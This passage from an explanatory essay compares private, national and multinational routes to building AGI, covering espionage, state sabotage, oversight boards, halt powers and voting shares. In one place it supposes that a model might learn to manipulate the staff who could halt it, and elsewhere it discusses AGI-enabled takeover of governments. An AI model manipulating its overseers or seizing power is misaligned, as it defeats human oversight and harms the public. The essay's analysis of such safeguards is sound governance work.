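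His point about speech is the strongest, because a government that owned part of a company could pressure it privately, without passing a law that anyone could challenge. His economic argument is weaker for AGI than for ordinary software. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and the argument gives no reason to think that the developer who took the most care over safety would win in the market. The American record is also less purely private than he suggests, since the internet grew out of a network that the Defense Department funded.

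Kahn's story also counts against Bostrom, because the airlines were private companies under close supervision, which is roughly what Bostrom recommends. His single AGI company, subsidised and protected from competitors, would be the kind of favoured monopoly that Thierer opposes. A defender of the company route therefore has to choose between many competing companies, which can't easily slow down, and one protected company with no competitors to keep it in check.

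### Rich shareholders

The most obvious objection is that shareholders are a small and wealthy group. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid adding to the danger. He objects that open investment would give founders and early investors huge rewards for making the world less safe. Sanders would address private ownership with a one-time 50% tax that the companies would pay in shares, according to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026). The government would get votes, board seats and the power to block decisions it considered bad for citizens.

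Bostrom replies that it would be wrong to confiscate money from people who invested under the existing rules. His model would still allow higher taxes, such as an extra ten percentage points on gains above a trillion dollars, though not rates close to 100%. Michael Bloomberg, the businessman and former mayor of New York, argues in *Government AI is a terrible idea* that the public already benefits through better services, new companies and tax revenue. If AI companies pay too little tax, he would change the tax code. Kalash (2026) suggests in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that governments could take small non-voting stakes and put the returns into a public fund.

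These are reasonable ways to share the money, but people who own no shares would gain no say over what the company builds except through governments, and their own governments may have no influence over an American company.

### What profit rewards

Companies might also build the wrong thing, or build it too quickly. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against the race to AGI, argues that AGI is so valuable to companies because it can replace workers one for one. Labour makes up a large part of the roughly $100 trillion world economy, and employers will pay far more for a system that does somebody's job than individuals will for a useful tool.

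Suppose a worker costs $60,000 a year. A tool that makes her 10% more productive is worth about $6,000 to her employer, while a system that does her whole job is worth up to $60,000. But a tool that doubled her output could also be worth $60,000 if the employer could sell everything she produced. Companies therefore have a profit motive to build very capable AI. Whether they also have one to build AI that replaces people depends on how much extra output customers want to buy.

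Governments could change this calculation. Bostrom says they could ban profitable activities that harm others, and use contracts or prizes to reward beneficial ones. He also says American law gives directors a good deal of freedom to consider things other than immediate profit, especially in a public benefit corporation, whose charter names a public purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic both use this form. He concedes, however, that if one company refuses to sell a harmful product, a competitor may sell it. This makes the directors' freedom much less useful to a company that expects to lose customers by being careful.

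A state project would have its own reasons to hurry. According to *Keep the Future Human*, military and intelligence leaders discussing AGI in private mostly ask how to get it first. A government doesn't need to replace workers to make money, but it may value speed as highly as a company does.

### A company too strong to govern

Companies' lack of an army is a useful safeguard only while armies are stronger than AI. Bostrom himself says that AGI could help run drones, plan military operations and carry out cyberattacks, even if nobody designed it for war. A company with a decisive strategic advantage might ignore a court order. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it can't be left to oligarchs.

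Bostrom replies that the government could watch the company closely, and that people inside a government could also use AI to seize power. Those officials would already have the soldiers and police that a company would first have to get past. A company that rents its data centres is also easier to stop, because the government can act through their owner. But close supervision requires officials who understand the company's work.

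One reader of Bostrom's paper raised a slower version of the problem. If the company became the richest and most powerful organisation in history, it could block later reforms and make a temporary arrangement permanent. Bostrom leaves those reforms to future decision-makers, who he hopes will have superintelligent advisers, but he doesn't explain how the decision-makers would make the company accept the reforms.

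### A state that takes over anyway

The opposite danger is that the home state won't leave such a powerful company alone. Another reader argued that under Trump the American government can't credibly guarantee anything. Bostrom called this an overstatement, since foreign investors still buy plenty of American assets, which suggests they trust the country's property law even if they doubt its other promises. The reader replied that he invests in America without trusting it, because he can't afford to miss the gains. Demand for American shares is therefore only weak evidence that foreigners would trust the government with something as important as AGI.

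A state can also take much of what matters without seizing any shares. Graylin and Rosenwasser report in Lawfare that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models. An order like this leaves every investor's shares and votes unchanged. Bostrom's legal protections would do little against it, because they protect foreigners' right to the profits from a system, not their right to use it. That might satisfy a pension fund, but probably not a foreign government worried about its security.

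## The case for a national government project

An export order lets a government decide who may use a company's models, but the company still decides what to build next. A government that wanted to make that decision too could bring frontier development into one national project, either by owning it or by directing the companies involved. People predicted this long before frontier AI existed.

### From a forecast to a recommendation

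In a footnote to a 2010 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers recalled asking cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, whether the American government might try to prevent advanced AI. They thought it wouldn't, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. In *Singularity Rising* (2012), the economist James Miller argued that a country with an obedient superintelligence would control everything and could immediately shut down its rivals' projects, so superintelligence would be far more useful to an army than atomic weapons. Governments might therefore rush to build one even if they knew that haste could destroy the world. In one of his scenarios, an American president tells his generals that the CIA has little hope of penetrating the Chinese programme because it has only twenty software engineers.

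Others who worried about AI soon disagreed over what governments would do. Some expected the American military to seize a promising project from a company such as Google, unless the military was already secretly ahead. Others thought governments had barely noticed the internet and would notice AI too late.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had criticised the company's security in an internal memo, made the best-known version of the forecast in June 2024. *IV. The Project*, part of his *Situational Awareness*, predicts that some form of government AGI project will be running by 2027 or 2028. He says his main claim is about what will happen, whether or not it is good. He draws on the American response to Covid. Few officials took the disease seriously in early 2020, yet within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. He expects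 a frightening demonstration of AI, such as a system helping a novice make a bioweapon, to have a similar effect. As of early December 2026, companies still run all the publicly known leading American projects, but the forecast period lasts until the end of 2028.

Five months after his essay, the idea reached Congress. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommends a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress created the Commission to advise it on the security risks of trade with China. All twelve members approved the report, which lists this first among its ten most important recommendations. They wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority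 for American defence orders, so that suppliers would have to fill the project's orders first.

The Commission is less clear about its goal than about the urgency of reaching it. It defines AGI as AI at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains, then adds that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to a definition of superintelligence. A programme aiming for the lower standard might finish years before one aiming for the higher.

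### Security against theft

Supporters of a national project usually begin with the risk of espionage. A spy who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, onto a drive has in effect stolen the model. Aschenbrenner argues that no private company could protect its weights if stealing them became the top priority of China's intelligence service. If he is right, China would soon have a copy of any superintelligence that a private company built first.

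Harris and Harris (2025), who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, reach the same conclusion in *America's Superintelligence Project* after interviewing more than 100 specialists, including laboratory staff and former special forces operators. They believe that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory, and they quote a researcher whose colleagues joked that theirs was "the leading Chinese AI lab". They point out that American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies but Chinese agencies are willing to, so Beijing may know more about OpenAI's latest work than Washington does. In the scenario that worries them most, a laboratory gets close to superintelligence, China copies what it needs and sabotages the laboratory, and Chinese companies then complete the superintelligence themselves.

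Most of this evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and Harris and Harris have redacted parts of their account, so outsiders can't check the claim about every laboratory. Some cases are public, including that of a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms. But the risk of theft shows only that laboratories need the state's protection. A government could vet a company's staff and guard its buildings without taking over its research, as it does with firms that make fighter jets.

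Aschenbrenner argues that adequate security would be very invasive. Researchers would work in sealed rooms under constant monitoring, with less freedom to leave their jobs, and the government would guard the data centres. A company under those conditions would be private mainly in name. Secrets could also leak from a state project. The physicist Klaus Fuchs described the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence while working on it at Los Alamos, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied the American design.

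### Legitimate command

The democratic argument is that nobody elected the people who run AI companies. Aschenbrenner compares superintelligence to the nuclear arsenal. Private firms make parts for American nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished one. He thinks the head of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government, and that the companies' safeguards have already failed. OpenAI's board, for example, dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within five days. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American state for much longer.

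This argument depends on the old restraints still working, but officers can't refuse orders that AI systems carry out. Harris and Harris say that traditional checks and balances would fail under superintelligence. A political appointee overseeing the project for four years might have more power than any leader in history. AI would also do more of the research, so fewer people inside the project would be in a position to object. Public ownership would make the person in charge formally answerable to voters, but enforcing that would require new institutions.

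The journalist Spencer Ackerman makes a left-wing case for public control. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argues that the government should seize the AI companies and pay their owners nothing, unlike France, which paid owners huge sums when it nationalised companies in the 1980s. He treats the issue as a question of sovereignty, in which the public has to prevail. He also attacks a draft law that Anthropic supports. As he describes it, regulators would block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage.

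Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers' and direct scarce supplies. The law is better suited to controlling companies than to confiscating them, and the constitutional right to compensation would be a serious obstacle to seizure. Seizure also poses a political difficulty, because Ackerman objects that the AI industry is embedding itself in the security state, and a president who seized the companies would be handing them to that same state.

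Some company leaders also see a case for public control. In March 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, Futurism reported Altman as saying it had long seemed to him that it "might be better" if building AGI were a government project. He added that this didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory. The journalist Casey Newton thought that Altman did not want the government to nationalise the companies, at least for the moment, so the remark is poor evidence that OpenAI would go along with a takeover. Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, warned more bluntly that nationalisation would follow if Silicon Valley took everyone's white-collar jobs and refused to help the military.

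### Winning a race

Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of a few months in superintelligence could decide a war, so he wants the West to pool its scientists and chips. Epoch AI's central estimates give a rough idea of the gain. The five leading American developers together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, three and a half times as many as OpenAI alone. With the cost of the largest training runs growing 2.4 times a year, that increase equals about 17 months of growth, though the project could make it only once. Using all of this hardware for research would also take it away from the companies' customers and shut down products that businesses everywhere depend on.

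Like Bostrom's single company, a merged project could pause without a domestic rival overtaking it. Aschenbrenner imagines a moment when safety tests look ambiguous and the leaders have to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. A national project could spend some of its lead on the delay. But he also imagines that an intelligence report arrives at the same time, saying that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. The pressure to continue would then be as strong as ever. (Whether one project or several would race harder is a dispute in its own right.)

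The three aims also conflict. Secrets are safest with a small group, but oversight requires giving more people access. Checks also slow down a project that is in a race. Harris and Harris acknowledge these trade-offs but insist that the checks be in place before anyone needs them, since it would be too late to add them once a few people had control.

### How to set one up

Aschenbrenner expects a national project to resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin more than a government department. It might be a joint venture between the government, the cloud companies and the laboratories. The laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Once the immediate danger had passed, the companies could develop civilian products from the work, much as Boeing used technology from its air force bombers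 in the 707 airliner.

Control of computing power would give the government its main leverage over anyone who didn't want to join. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the president might be able to use the Defense Production Act to direct so many chips to the project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The companies would keep their names, shareholders and existing products, but they could no longer do independent frontier research. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act allows this without the approval of Congress or the courts.

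Staffing would be harder. According to Harris and Harris, a large fraction of the frontier researchers in American laboratories are Chinese nationals, and the Chinese government is known to put pressure on people who have family or money in China. A project that included these researchers would have to accept some risk or watch them very closely, but if it excluded them all, it would lose many of its best people, some of whom might work for Chinese laboratories instead.

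Hastings-Woodhouse asks what internal checks would make a centralised government AGI project safer, and most of her answers concern who can stop the project. She takes no position on whether a government should centralise AGI development.

| Role | Power |
|---|---|
| Any member of the technical staff | Can trigger an immediate, short halt to a training run |
| Duty officer | Carries out the halt |
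| Board of technical experts | Approves each new stage by supermajority and decides whether to resume after a halt |
| President | Can order an immediate halt |
| Internal auditors | Check compliance and look for weaknesses in the safety methods |
| Risk-monitoring team | Estimates the chance of catastrophe before each stage |

The duty officer would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. A saboteur could abuse the right to halt a run, so a longer pause would need more senior approval. Employees who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous by sending a representative to argue for them. The idea of letting junior staff stop the work comes partly from Toyota, where anyone on the production line can pull a cord to halt the line.

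The AGI board would have more authority than its closest precedents. In 1945 a civilian committee advised the president on atomic energy, but its four scientific advisers weren't full members and couldn't bind anyone. Today the Energy Department has to respond to recommendations from a safety board for nuclear weapons plants, but it doesn't have to accept them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the AGI board a binding vote before training starts, after the main phase of training, before staff use a model internally, and before the model gets wider access to computers or data. At each stage the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going ahead is safe.

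She doubts that anyone yet knows how to write such a case for systems much more capable than today's, so she expects that a project following her rules would have to pause. A government that had founded the project to win a race would find a pause hard to accept.

Nuclear weapons are also a poor model for controlling the people who would operate a superintelligence. An officer who controls a missile can choose little more than whether to launch it and at what target, so requiring a code and a second key is a strong check. Because someone who controls a superintelligence can ask it for anything, Harris and Harris suggest that the project would need some way to validate the instructions themselves, but they leave open how that would work.

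### The Manhattan Project comparison

When the American government began its atomic bomb programme, the people who understood nuclear fission worked in universities. Companies such as DuPont knew how to build enormous factories, but none made or sold atomic bombs, so the government could assemble the project without taking away anyone's business. Today, most of the people who know how to train frontier AI work for a few companies, which pay them more than any ministry could and already sell the models they build. Anyone can also download open models that are only months behind the best, and the government could not recover those copies by seizing laboratories.

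Large companies can now also fund work on the scale of the Manhattan Project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts that project's cost at 0.4% of American GDP. The same share of today's economy would be roughly $130 billion, which is less than Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Meta each plans to invest in 2026 (though not all of that is for AI). In 1942 only a government could pay for the work, but a government project today would need some other justification, such as security or legitimacy.

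The comparison does show that a slow government can change quickly. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the bomb in a 1939 letter, but the official committee gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research, and in 1941 it ignored a British report on the bomb for months. The full effort began that December. Leo Szilard, who drafted Einstein's letter, thought that official slowness had delayed the project by at least a year. Aschenbrenner concludes that it would be better to start early this time, because if the government steps in late, spies may already have taken everything.

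One uncomfortable fact is that work on the bomb continued after the original reason for it disappeared. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would get there first. In late 1944 American investigators found German papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos soon afterwards, but hardly anyone went with him. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested their first bomb in July.

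Officials had several reasons to continue. The country was still at war with Japan, and they had spent nearly $2 billion that they would have to explain to Congress. Some were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Rotblat later recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes separating the analysts who track foreign projects from the people building AGI, so that the builders can't exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. This is sensible, but it wouldn't have been enough in 1944, when the Manhattan Project continued despite accurate intelligence about Germany's bomb program. A project founded to beat China could likewise continue after the race is over, unless its founders decide in advance what evidence would justify ending it.

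### Bureaucracy and military aims

The most common objection is that governments are bad at software. They hire slowly and pay poorly, and their websites often break. Supporters usually reply by pointing to the internet's military origins and to the National Security Agency, which was long ahead of others in cryptography. Both sides can find good examples because government research varies so much. Aschenbrenner admits that he isn't confident a government project would be competent, but he thinks leaving superintelligence to start-ups is closer to praying for the best. His proposed joint venture would leave most of the engineering to the people who do it now, so the greater danger might be slow decisions at the top.

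A single project might also choose the wrong design, as Thierer would expect. It could reduce this risk by funding several approaches at once. The Manhattan Project developed three ways to enrich uranium, as well as a plutonium bomb, because nobody knew which would work. But its leaders could confirm that a bomb worked by detonating one, while an AI that looks safe in tests may still be unsafe.

The objection about military aims is harder to answer. Harris and Harris want the project to disrupt similar projects abroad from the start and to put each useful new capability quickly into offensive operations, which is far from Friendly AI. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that when influential people describe AI as a matter of national survival, they make a race seem necessary and a pause or a deal with rivals seem naive. Aschenbrenner could reply that superintelligence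 would be a weapon however anyone described it. He would also offer other countries, including dictatorships, a share of its peaceful benefits and a promise not to attack them with it if they gave up their own projects. But they would have to trust that promise after the United States had gained the power to break it.

### Rivals who might not wait

An openly declared race gives other countries a reason to join it or to stop the leader. Hendrycks and colleagues think that they would try to stop the leader, because a state that lost control of a superintelligence would endanger everyone, and a state that kept control could dominate its rivals. Other countries could secretly corrupt a training run, attack the data centre's computers or, as a last resort, bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual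 assured destruction, and believe that the leading AI powers are already in it.

States have sabotaged dangerous projects before, though they don't always try or succeed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear programme and the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

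A national project could be an especially good target for rivals, because it would put the best researchers and chips in one place for an openly hostile purpose. But rivals might attack a company for the same reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues already describe the biggest corporate efforts as "AI Manhattan Projects", so their argument counts against any attempt to gain supremacy, whether by a company or a government. Supporters of a national project would add that a government can defend a site much better than a company can.

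Better defences might make matters worse, though. Suppose a rival expects a successful American project to do it 100 units of harm. Reprisals for covert sabotage would do it 10 units of harm, and the consequences of a missile strike would do it 60. If either attack were certain to stop the project, covert sabotage would be worthwhile once the rival put the project's chance of success above 10%. If the Americans made covert sabotage impossible, the rival would have no worthwhile option until that chance reached 60%, and then its best option would be a missile strike. The defences would give the project more time, but could lead to war at the end of it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches the same conclusion without the numbers, warning that deterrence would be dangerously unstable if only missile strikes could still stop a project.

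Deterrence also requires each side to see what the other is doing and to be able to interfere with it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend being transparent about data centres, building them far from cities, and warning clearly about what would provoke an attack. A national project designed to keep secrets would withhold much of this information, and its rivals might then attack based only on a guess.

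How much an American project would provoke China depends partly on whether China is already racing. Harris and Harris think it is, and cite Chinese plans to spend about a quarter of a trillion dollars, adjusted for local prices, on infrastructure. If they are right, an American project might change little. If China's leaders are mainly interested in useful products, announcing an American project could persuade them to start the rival programme it was meant to beat. Aschenbrenner would invite Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries to join, partly for their resources and partly because allies could help check how the United States used its power. Including them would leave the project with fewer potential enemies, though China would still be one.

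## The case for a project shared by several states

Supporters of the coalition route want several governments to share control of the project, rather than have allies contribute to one that the United States controls. They argue that the first AGI might give its builder a decisive strategic advantage, in which case the managers of a single company or the government of a single nation could decide what happens to everyone else. If several governments had to agree before the project did anything important, none of them would hold supreme power over the rest.

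The claim that only a coalition could manage this depends on somebody gaining such an advantage. If Hanson is right that leads fade, competition among companies and states would also prevent any supreme power, without anyone having to negotiate a treaty. The claim also depends on the coalition's members being able to block one another. If one state runs the computers and the others only receive reports, the coalition is in effect a national project. Membership, votes and ownership therefore matter a great deal.

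### A laboratory, a satellite network and a fighter jet

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954, when particle accelerators were becoming too expensive for any one of them. Each member state has one vote on its council and pays roughly in proportion to its national income. The founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. Not everyone who calls for a "CERN for AI" wants it to build AGI. In *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, Koukoulopoulos (2026) sought a way for scientists to respond together after OpenAI announced a solution to a famous mathematical problem.

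Intelsat, the satellite consortium, was more like a business. The United States and its partners set it up in 1964 with votes in proportion to investment. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created, represented the United States and began with 61% of the votes. On important questions it needed the support of members with another 12.5%, so it could block any decision but couldn't make the important ones alone. The permanent agreement that replaced these temporary rules in 1973 limited any member to 40% of the votes. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) favours Intelsat as a model because AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses, unlike the work of CERN or the Manhattan Project.

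*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explores a public-private partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies. Belfield's closest example is the F-35 fighter programme, which Lockheed Martin leads. Allies share the cost, and the amount each pays affects how much technology it receives and how soon it gets the aircraft. Belfield admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending. As a pilot, the AI partnership would order the next generation of chips in advance, build one computing cluster and train one model. If that went well, chip-makers might eventually sell their best chips only to the partnership.

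| | CERN | Intelsat under its 1964 rules | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Mostly European states | States willing to invest | The United States, democratic allies and companies |
| Votes | One per state | In proportion to investment | Probably none; the US government decides after consulting |
| Ownership | The organisation owns its machines | Members own the satellites in proportion to investment | Governments and companies share the investment |
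| Access to results | Open publication | Paid use of the network | Remote access, or copies for licensed bodies in member countries |

Belfield thinks the comparison with CERN fails because frontier AI has such important military uses. CERN can publish everything because its results, such as measurements of the Higgs boson, are of no use in war. An AGI laboratory that published everything would give everyone technology with military uses, but if it kept secrets, it would find it much harder to include rival states. Even CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

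### Company, nation or alliance

Belfield ranks a private, a national and an allied project on seven properties.

| Property | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy and safety | Allied | National | Private |
| Security against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

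He puts companies last on safety because they have to satisfy investors and wouldn't bear all the harm from the risks they take. A national project could enforce the strictest security, but other states would fear its purpose. They would have less reason to fear a surprise attack from an alliance, because its leader would first have to secretly persuade several governments and companies to take part.

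The allied project does best overall if each first place counts as one point, each second as two and each third as three. It scores 10, while the other two score 16 each. These totals weight every property equally, even though a project has to start before it can have any of the other properties. Belfield offers the ranking as a contribution to a debate on which experts have not reached consensus.

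Ranking the allied project first for legitimacy and resistance to misuse seems generous. Belfield expects the American government to insist on making the decisions, so the allies' main protection would be their ability to object or leave. This leverage is strongest at the beginning, when the project needs their money and equipment. Once the project has the chips and a trained model, the United States could do without the allies.

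Allies have some bargaining power before that point. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Taiwan and South Korea make the chips. Belfield suggests that the allies could threaten to start a joint project without the United States, but he calls this a second-best option because the East Asian allies rely on America for defence against China. The allies would also start far behind. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, compared with 15% for China and about 5% for the European Union.

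### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* would give the allies votes. It proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence closely, and the other four are important to the supply of chips. Taiwan would not be a founder, but it could invest under the name "Chinese Taipei". The project would hire one or more companies to develop the AGI.

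| Holder | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Other members and companies, which buy in by stages | 23% |

Votes follow these shares, except that companies get none. A simple majority settles ordinary questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions require two-thirds of the votes. These include which company to hire, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and what limits to put on the AI's goals, for example to stop it being loyal to one country or person. The idea is that most of the benefit of sharing control comes from a few decisions. Letting the United States manage the rest makes the plan easier for it to accept and avoids a lot of bureaucracy.

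The founders together hold 67% of the votes, just over the two-thirds they need. If another founder refuses, the United States has to find votes elsewhere. But the other members could not pass anything without the United States, because they have only 48% between them.

The rules might also let the United States make even the major decisions alone. If companies bought 22 of the 23 points on sale and their non-voting shares didn't count towards the total, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 78 votes, which is exactly two-thirds. In its summary of the plan, Forethought also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, which would prevent this, but it leaves that condition out of the draft treaty.

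The draft treaty would make members ask the project's permission before training a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations, about 50 times as many as GPT-4 took. They would also have to let the project check that the model was not learning to automate much of AI research. In return, members could buy advanced chips and would receive profits in proportion to their investment.

Countries that stayed out could also benefit if they did no unauthorised frontier training and didn't attack the members. They would get some of the profits, paid access to certain models, a fair share of newly valuable resources and a promise that the project would respect their sovereignty. Non-members that didn't meet these conditions would lose all AI-related trade. China could join, but not as a founder.

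Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Every founder's leader would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights. Cryptographers can split a secret into nine pieces, for example, so that any five recover it but four reveal nothing. Forethought admits that the United States might not accept shared switches, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

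### Would the United States agree?

Forethought lists several reasons for the American government to join. Allies would share the cost and help secure the supply of chips. Some researchers might be more willing to work for an international project, especially if they disliked the sitting president. If these benefits weren't enough, allies could threaten to withhold equipment, sell it to China or ban their citizens from working on American AI.

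Many of these threats seem far-fetched today, but Forethought expects governments to behave differently if they believe that superintelligence is close and that another country might soon be able to disempower them. It thinks an international project would be more likely if American leaders expected an intelligence explosion, but doubts they will. They are more likely to see AI as another technology on the scale of electricity, in which case cost-sharing would be one of the better arguments for a joint project.

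The proposal tentatively describes a shared project as both feasible and desirable, but raises concerns about its unusual form of government, slow or poor decisions, and concentrated power. The author has since become more hesitant, because AI that improves its own software may advance less explosively than once expected, and ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI do what people intend. Either would strengthen the case for well-regulated companies. Forethought published the series in January 2026 as work in progress and doesn't currently plan to continue it.

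### A project that becomes a government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), part of the same series, gives a more dramatic reason to care about voting rules. It argues that the first project to build AGI might turn into a world government without anyone planning it. Somebody has to decide what goals to give the AI and who can change them, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, the board would control systems that could automate nearly the whole economy, disarm every army and prevent anyone else from building a rival. The board might hand this power back, but only if it chose to, and it would already be the single agency at the top that Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires.

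A private company is the least likely builder to reach this position, because its government could take it over first. A coalition of states might be the most likely, because it would have more military power than any of its members, could control the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer strong countries outside to resist it. A coalition can therefore make a singleton more likely even if it prevents one nation from dominating the others.

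Forethought responds to the danger of one bad world authority by arguing that a group of democracies is a better starting point than one country or one chief executive. Each member would insist on checks because it feared the others, and if one government turned authoritarian, the rest could oppose it. Forethought would fix each country's share of the votes so that no country could gain power by rapidly creating new citizens, perhaps digital ones. It would also make the arrangement temporary, with permanent rules to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

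Intelsat's members replaced their temporary rules with ones that gave the United States less control. But the United States still needed the other members' investment and business, whereas a government with a superintelligence may not need anyone else. Changing the treaty for AGI would take two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could keep the temporary rules by refusing to change them.

Most of humanity would still have little say. The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, or 9% of the world's population. Forethought argues that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is an improvement of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31%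 in the countries likely to join a project. This is a fair argument that a democratic coalition would be much better than a dictatorship. It is a weaker argument for leaving out Nigerians or Indians, who would receive promises from the coalition but could not vote it out.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments once considered putting the most dangerous technology of the time under international ownership. In March 1946 a group of American advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. They thought inspectors alone would fail, because a state could secretly divert material from plants that it ran. Under their plan, anyone but the authority who built such a plant would obviously be breaking the rules. They also wanted to spread the plants among several countries, so that a state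 that seized those on its own territory would gain no great advantage over the rest. Forethought gives a similar reason for scattering data centres.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no great power could veto them. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had, but only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy any they had within three months, and agree on controls afterwards.

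Neither side would make the first concession. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto in an organisation where the United States could usually count on a majority, and it didn't want foreigners inspecting its industry. It already had a bomb programme and was receiving secrets from spies. On 30 December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan couldn't work without Soviet cooperation. Historians disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any offer.

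An AGI treaty would face the same problem if it asked China to stop frontier training in return for American promises about the future. Forethought's voting rules might be even less attractive to a rival than Baruch's. He wanted to end every country's veto over punishments, including America's, while Forethought would let the United States block everything. But allies could begin a joint AGI project without China, as Intelsat began without the Soviet Union, which set up a competing network in 1971.

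According to Belfield, the International Atomic Energy Agency grew out of President Eisenhower's idea of an international "nuclear bank" that would hold fissile material. The agency that governments eventually created mostly inspects instead. States have been more willing to let inspectors in than to hand over ownership of their fissile material.

### Delays and spies

International projects can be slow. ITER, a fusion reactor that grew out of a 1985 meeting between Reagan and Gorbachev, got its founding agreement in 2006 and is still under construction. Intelsat, by contrast, launched its first satellite eight months after its members signed the 1964 agreements. It moved quickly because Comsat was already working on the satellite and the members postponed most of the permanent rules. An AGI project that hired an existing laboratory might start quickly for the same reasons.

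Forethought has also suggested a global convention for an emergency. When AI crossed certain thresholds, the United States would pause development for a month while countries drafted treaties. A month is very little time for this. The conference that completed the UN Charter in 1945 took two months, even though its delegates started from a draft.

Slow decisions may be useful if they make the project hesitate before releasing a dangerous model, but they become a liability if a rival is catching up, or if the members know something is wrong and can't agree how to fix it.

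Adding countries also gives spies more ways in. If each of nine countries has an independent 5% chance of sending someone who passes secrets to a rival, the chance that at least one does is 37%. Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet spy at Los Alamos, came with the British team. Some Americans on the Manhattan Project were spies too, so excluding foreigners wouldn't have been enough. Belfield would keep the computers in the United States under American security, and he points out that US allies already handle highly sensitive intelligence. Forethought's split weights would make a finished model harder to steal, but a researcher could still tell a rival how the project trained it.

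### China and the present talks

Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable because of the risk of theft. He would instead use the allied project to reassure China. The project could share edited safety reports with China and perhaps allow inspections, as the United States and Russia did under their nuclear arms treaties. A large training run would also be harder to hide in a project with several members. This openness might reduce China's fear of a surprise attack, but China would still depend on a project it didn't control.

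The two countries might also disagree about the project's purpose. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a report on a 2018 workshop, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues warn that defining good AI by its respect for human rights may reflect a Western view that China doesn't share. They recommend cooperating first on concrete, lower-stakes matters, so that the two sides have working relationships when they need them.

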